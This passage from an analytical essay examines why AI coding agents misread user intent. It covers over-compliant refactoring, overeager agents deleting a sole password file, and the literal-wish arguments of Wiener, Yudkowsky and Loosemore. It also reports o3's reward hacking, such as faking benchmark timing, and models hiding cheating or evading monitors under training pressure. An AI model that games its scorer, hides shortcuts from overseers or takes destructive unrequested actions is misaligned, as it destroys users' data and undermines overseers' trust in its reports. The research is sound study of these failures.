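Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest but often started again at the next request. Its total churn was 16.1, compared with 9.9 for GPT-5.5, which rarely stopped. Most of the improvement in standard measures of code quality came in the first turn, so the later edits mainly took up reviewers' time. On the student projects, which were much larger, churn before the first stop ranged from 0.47 to 0.88.

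Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues call this over-compliance and connect it to the way training on human approval rewards agreement, although their experiment did not vary the training. In one respect, the agents read the instruction too literally. The user said "refactor", and the agents refactored (GPT-5.4 did so ten times in a row), even when this no longer served the usual purpose of improving the code.

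It is less clear that the agents should have refused. A developer who asks for more refactoring ten times presumably wants something changed, and the simulated developer was not allowed to say what. The researchers describe this user as deliberately demanding and "semi-adversarial". They also count it as a failure when an agent says that no edit is needed but edits the code in the same turn. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7 per cent of the turns in which it said this, though the figure is approximate because the software that detected these statements was right about 72 per cent of the time. But Askell and Carlsmith want a model to voice its concerns when it disagrees with a user's choice and then respect that choice, which can look much the same in a transcript. Asking for a concrete goal would have been appropriate under either reading, and the agents did this in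 275 of the 454 turns without edits.

### Agents that do more than the task

Editing too much clean code wastes time, but some unrequested actions destroy things. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth, ".env.old", looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the two junk files and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in this example deleted the passwords.

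Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if it falls outside what the user authorised, "explicitly or implicitly", and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. The main difficulty is working out what the user authorised implicitly. They ran the same scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, and found that agents were much better at respecting written limits than at inferring unwritten ones. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the paragraph and in 17.1 per cent of the runs without it. Across the models they compared, removing the paragraph raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points.

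The software around the model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the agent product it ran in. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Some of that advantage may arise because an agent that pauses takes fewer actions of any kind.

Other tests give a wide range of rates. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51 per cent of 10,000 runs, but it adapts its scenarios to provoke such behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the worst results among the agents tested were unintended changes to code in 59.33 per cent of cases and changes to unrelated files in 21.50 per cent of file-management tasks, though many of these changes may have been harmless. None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user's request leads to damage. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied,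 90.5 per cent of the episodes led only to lost effort or trust, and 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. But the developers were watching, and most of the problems shown as resolved in the transcripts required an explicit correction from them.

### Letting the cost of a wrong guess decide

Reading instructions literally gives users control because they can predict the result from their words and change it by changing the words. Reading instructions freely saves users from writing down everything they take for granted, for example that a bug fix should be in the same language as the rest of the code. Neither is better for every action, and an agent can use both within a single task.

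A simple calculation shows when to guess. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. If the answer to a question would settle the matter, guessing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

Suppose that a question costs the user one minute and the agent is 95 per cent sure what the user wants.

| Action | Cost if the guess is wrong | Expected cost of guessing | Confidence needed to skip the question |
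|---|---|---|---|
| Change a function that the user can restore | 5 minutes | 0.25 minutes | 80% |
| Delete the only copy of a password file | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 99.8% |

Even when an agent is equally sure what the user meant in two cases, it should go ahead with an action the user can reverse and ask before a destructive one. DWIM should therefore have asked before correcting "delete *$", even if its guess was usually right. OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2 likewise allows assumptions that the user can reverse and requires a question before destructive actions.

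The drawbacks of asking also vary. An agent that works overnight may wait eight hours for an answer, which makes guessing tempting even when a mistake would be serious. The agent can instead send the question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. GPT-6.2 can do this if the developer provides a suitable tool. Frequent questions cause another problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to approving everything, and then a question before a dangerous step offers little protection.

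The calculation also requires the agent to know L, which it may badly misjudge. A file called ".env.old" looks worthless, and an agent that hasn't checked for other copies can't tell that deleting it would set the user back ten hours. When L is uncertain, taking a reversible action is safer than relying on a confident guess. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover any that matter. An agent tidying the folder could have moved the password file to another folder, where the user could still find it.

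## Whether literal behaviour comes from not understanding or from not aiming at the intent

An agent that deletes the only copy of a password file may be unable to work out that the user needs it. Or it may be able to work this out but delete the file anyway, because its training favoured finishing the job. Better information about the user would help in the first case, but in the second it would help only if the agent's training or design made it act on that information. People debated these two explanations long before coding agents existed.

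### Wishes that come true

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to the magic in old tales, which is usually "literal-minded". In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory machine kills his son. Wiener also warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. In another of his examples, a machine that learned strategy from a war game could win on points and destroy its own country, if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

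Wiener blamed incomplete communication about the purpose, together with machines that act too fast for people to interrupt, rather than a lack of machine intelligence. Draughts programs of the time could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

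Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) tells a similar story about an imaginary device, the "Outcome Pump", that understands nothing. It resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building identifies her with a photograph, then sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further the mother gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

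Each patch rules out one bad route, but the user's judgement of a route depends on many things besides distance, including the mother's health, her state of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The pump works much like a synthesizer that ranks programs:

P(outcome) ∝ ordinary probability × chance of no reset.

Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. The explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if the wish makes it more than 10,000 times as likely as the rescue to avoid a reset. With a milder wish, the rescue would be more likely than the explosion, but the chance of no rescue would also be larger. The danger therefore depends on how strongly the device optimises for the stated quantity and on what the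 wish leaves out.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such failures *perverse instantiation*, in which a superintelligent machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. For example, a machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. Bostrom added that the machine may fully understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what the programmers meant.

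### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that these stories contradict themselves. In one, a machine programmed to maximise happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the story calls the machine superintelligent. He also cites Bill Hibbard's 2006 reply to a story about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

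Loosemore's main argument is that an intelligent machine would know it can make mistakes, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protest that a plan violates their intentions, the protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. The stories work only if the machine carries on anyway, as if its conclusions could not be mistaken, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a machine that noticed this contradiction to redesign itself so that many weak constraints together guide its behaviour, as he believes they do in people.

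Critics answered Loosemore in an online discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* They argued that the machine need not consider itself infallible. It can believe the protest and conclude that the programmers made a mistake in writing its goal, but this belief gives it no reason to act differently if the goal mentions only happiness. Loosemore replied that carrying on despite knowing about the mistake was what he meant by the doctrine. He granted that some planning methods would produce this behaviour, but argued that a machine built on them would behave too incoherently to learn enough about the world to be dangerous.

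AlphaEvolve is some evidence against that last claim. It exploited flaws in its scoring code and improved on known results in mathematics, so pursuing a score literally did not make it incompetent. However, AlphaEvolve only searches for mathematical objects, and Loosemore was writing about machines that have to understand the world in general.

Much of the disagreement is about what the machine's goal refers to. If the goal contains a fixed definition of happiness, such as a certain brain state, the programmers' protests don't affect whether the machine has achieved it. If the goal is to bring about whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", their protests are evidence about the goal, and a competent machine would change its plan. The robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has a goal of the second kind, because it earns a reward that only the human knows.

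### The reply as three premises

Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's objection in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligent machine could predict what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they could. But he argued that this would be part of its knowledge of the world, while its goal would still be the one the programmers had written when they understood less. Telling the machine to adopt better goals once it was intelligent enough would not solve this, because the early version would already need a criterion for "better", and the programmers would have to write that too.

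The reply has three premises:

1. The system has a model of what the user wants.
2. Something other than this model, such as a formula or a score, selected the system's behaviour.
3. Having the model does not change that selection.

If all three hold, a system can predict that the user will object to a result and produce it anyway. The table applies them to three kinds of system.

| System | Does it model the intent? | What selects its behaviour? | Does the model of intent affect the selection? |
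|---|---|---|---|
| Classical synthesizer | No | A formula, tests or examples, plus a ranking | It has no such model |
| Pragmatic synthesizer | Yes, but only through how users choose examples | The examples and this model | Yes, by design |
| Language model | Yes, broadly | Text prediction, then human ratings and test scores | It depends on the training |

The first premise is false for a classical synthesizer, so Bensinger's reply does not explain why it returns an empty list. But a lack of understanding does not fully explain this either. Suppose someone added a component to GenProg that read the name "sort" and correctly predicted that the user wants to keep all the elements. The prediction would help only if the fitness score used it. If the score still counted only the tests passed, the program that returns an empty list would survive as before.

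For a language model, the first premise is largely true and the third is uncertain. Bensinger was writing about a machine whose programmers write its goal by hand, which nobody does for a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers at once, and the same numbers produce both the model's predictions of what people want and its actions. The model's understanding could therefore come to guide its behaviour without anyone programming the connection, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

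### Buggy prompts and the Codex definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained on public code. It also proposes a way to distinguish misalignment from inability. A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both:

- outputting A
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

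A system counts as having an ability even if it appears only after a better prompt or a small amount of further training. By this definition, a classical synthesizer that returns the wrong sorting program is not misaligned, because it cannot determine which program each user wants.

To test Codex, the researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 programming problems. One was meant to list the planets between two given planets. It works for Mercury and Uranus, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing when it should return Venus. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or no solutions.

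Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because buggy code on GitHub often comes with more buggy code. A larger model is better at matching its context, including the quality of the code in it. If inability were the main cause, we would expect the gap to shrink as models improved.

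The evidence for the second half of the definition is weaker. Codex wrote good code after correct examples, so it could output A. But the researchers assumed, and did not demonstrate, that a little further training would teach it to recognise a request for correct code. They also considered whether the bugs had simply confused Codex, but thought this unlikely to matter much because its training data contained plenty of poor code.

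A later experiment shows how hard it is to rule out confusion as the cause of a failure. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small models on finishing partly written programs. Their programs passed the tests 41.1 to 54.9 per cent of the time when the beginnings were correct, but only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when the beginnings contained a potential bug. Even with no beginning at all, they passed 3.9 to 9.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models overlooked small changes in the code or fell back on common patterns. A model that doesn't detect a bug cannot be ignoring the user's wish to avoid it, so these failures may not be misalignment in the Codex sense.

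### Asking a model about its shortcuts

Newer models can answer questions about what the user wanted. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in 2025. The report describes shortcuts that several models, mainly OpenAI's o3, took in software and AI research tasks. In the first example, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared the routine's output with a correct answer. The routine o3 wrote searched the running program for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

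METR asked o3 ten times whether its first such plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. METR contrasts this with an older system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and earned points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. That system had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong.

The ten answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the shortcut as unwanted, which is what the second half of the Codex definition requires. They are weaker evidence that o3 used this knowledge while writing the code, because the question came afterwards and prompted o3 to look for a problem. Similarly, a student can spot a mistake that they missed while writing once a teacher points to the line.

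The reasoning o3 wrote before acting is more direct evidence. METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in this reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it discussed the shortcuts in much the same terms as o3's final output.

On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcuts did fit the user's intention. METR also considers whether models treat such tasks as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. To make the stakes clearer, METR told o3 that its work would help scientists with real research, but o3 still took the shortcut in 14 of 20 attempts. Instructions not to cheat also had little effect. METR acknowledges that the story about scientists was somewhat contrived, and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

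The tasks do not seem to have been confusing. METR had paid people to attempt the same tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

### When the grader and the user disagree

The best test of the third premise would hold a model's beliefs about the user fixed and see whether its behaviour still follows the score. OpenAI and Apollo Research came close to this with an experiment that implanted beliefs in o3 about its grader. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that they also implanted beliefs about what users and developers wanted, and that o3 strongly favoured the grader when the grader and these people disagreed. Misunderstanding can't easily explain this result, because the researchers had supplied the information about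 what people wanted.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's report of May 2026, writes that models often seem to know they are acting against instructions and take steps to hide this from users. Rogero also cites Thaman's finding that in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale in its reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The models may sincerely misjudge what the user would accept, in which case the first premise fails for those episodes, or they may be making an excuse. We can't tell which from the reasoning text alone.

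Some findings count against the third premise, at least in its strongest form. Stricter wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the self-contained problems in ImpossibleBench, so stating the intent more clearly can change what a model does. Training can also make a large difference. The models in Gray Swan's tests cheated at very different rates, probably because the companies trained them differently rather than because some understand ordinary requests so much better than others.

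Training on human judgements seems to help mainly in situations like those the judges saw. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

A method called *inoculation prompting* was more successful. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. The model may learn the same exploits, but using them no longer violates its instructions, and it becomes less likely to misbehave in other ways. The actions and the score can be identical with or without this permission, so what the model learns must depend partly on what it takes the user to want. Researchers do not fully understand why the method works, and later studies have found gaps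 in it.

So the third premise does not always hold for language models. A model's understanding of the user influences its behaviour, but that influence can be too weak to determine what the model does when training has rewarded something else.

### The training signal is also a specification

Language models have arguably made the old warning about literal specifications obsolete. If a user asks a model for a plan to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing the building up. The user doesn't have to list the mother's health, her state of mind and the dog, because the model learned from human writing what people care about in a rescue. Training like InstructGPT's then gets the model to use this knowledge when it answers requests.

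This change removes much of the burden that formal specifications place on the people who write them. It is also why some people cite *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as a failed prediction. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in a preface he added in May 2024. The essay's point was how much information it takes to specify a machine's goal, and he wrote that it had never been about what an AI could understand or predict. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI.

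The reply to the optimistic view is that developers still have to select the behaviour somehow, and whatever criterion they use is also a specification. Rogero recounts a harmless example that OpenAI came across in 2026. The company had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began to mention goblins, which nobody had asked for, and OpenAI then strengthened the habit by using some of their answers to train newer models. The models satisfied the reward model literally, although they could have explained what "nerdy" means.

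Replacing tests with a judge that understands the request reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose that training rewards a coding model partly for passing tests, with weight 1 − w, and partly for satisfying a judge, with weight w. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and then satisfies both. A shortcut always passes the tests, but the judge catches it with probability c. The average rewards are

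honest attempt: p
shortcut: (1 − w) + w(1 − c) = 1 − wc.

Honesty therefore earns more reward on average only when p > 1 − wc. If the judge counts for half the reward and catches 80 per cent of shortcuts, the model must be able to solve more than 60 per cent of such tasks honestly. If the judge catches only 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. On a task that the model can solve one time in ten, even a perfect judge would have to count for more than nine-tenths of the reward. This may help explain why METR and others see so much cheating on very hard tasks.

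Developers could penalize every shortcut that the judge catches. But training would still reward shortcuts that the judge misses, and METR warns that the model may learn to hide its cheating. It cites experiments in which strong training against a monitor led models to evade it and keep cheating. In 2021, the Codex researchers similarly worried that a capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good on careful inspection but does something harmful.

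METR suggests instead that when the monitor finds a shortcut, developers fix the scoring code so that the shortcut no longer works, without punishing the model for getting caught. This puts less pressure on the model to deceive the monitor, but someone still has to recognise the shortcut. METR's reviewers could often do so because the models openly described what they were doing. Without such descriptions, telling a clever optimisation from a cheat can require close reading of the code and expert knowledge of the task.
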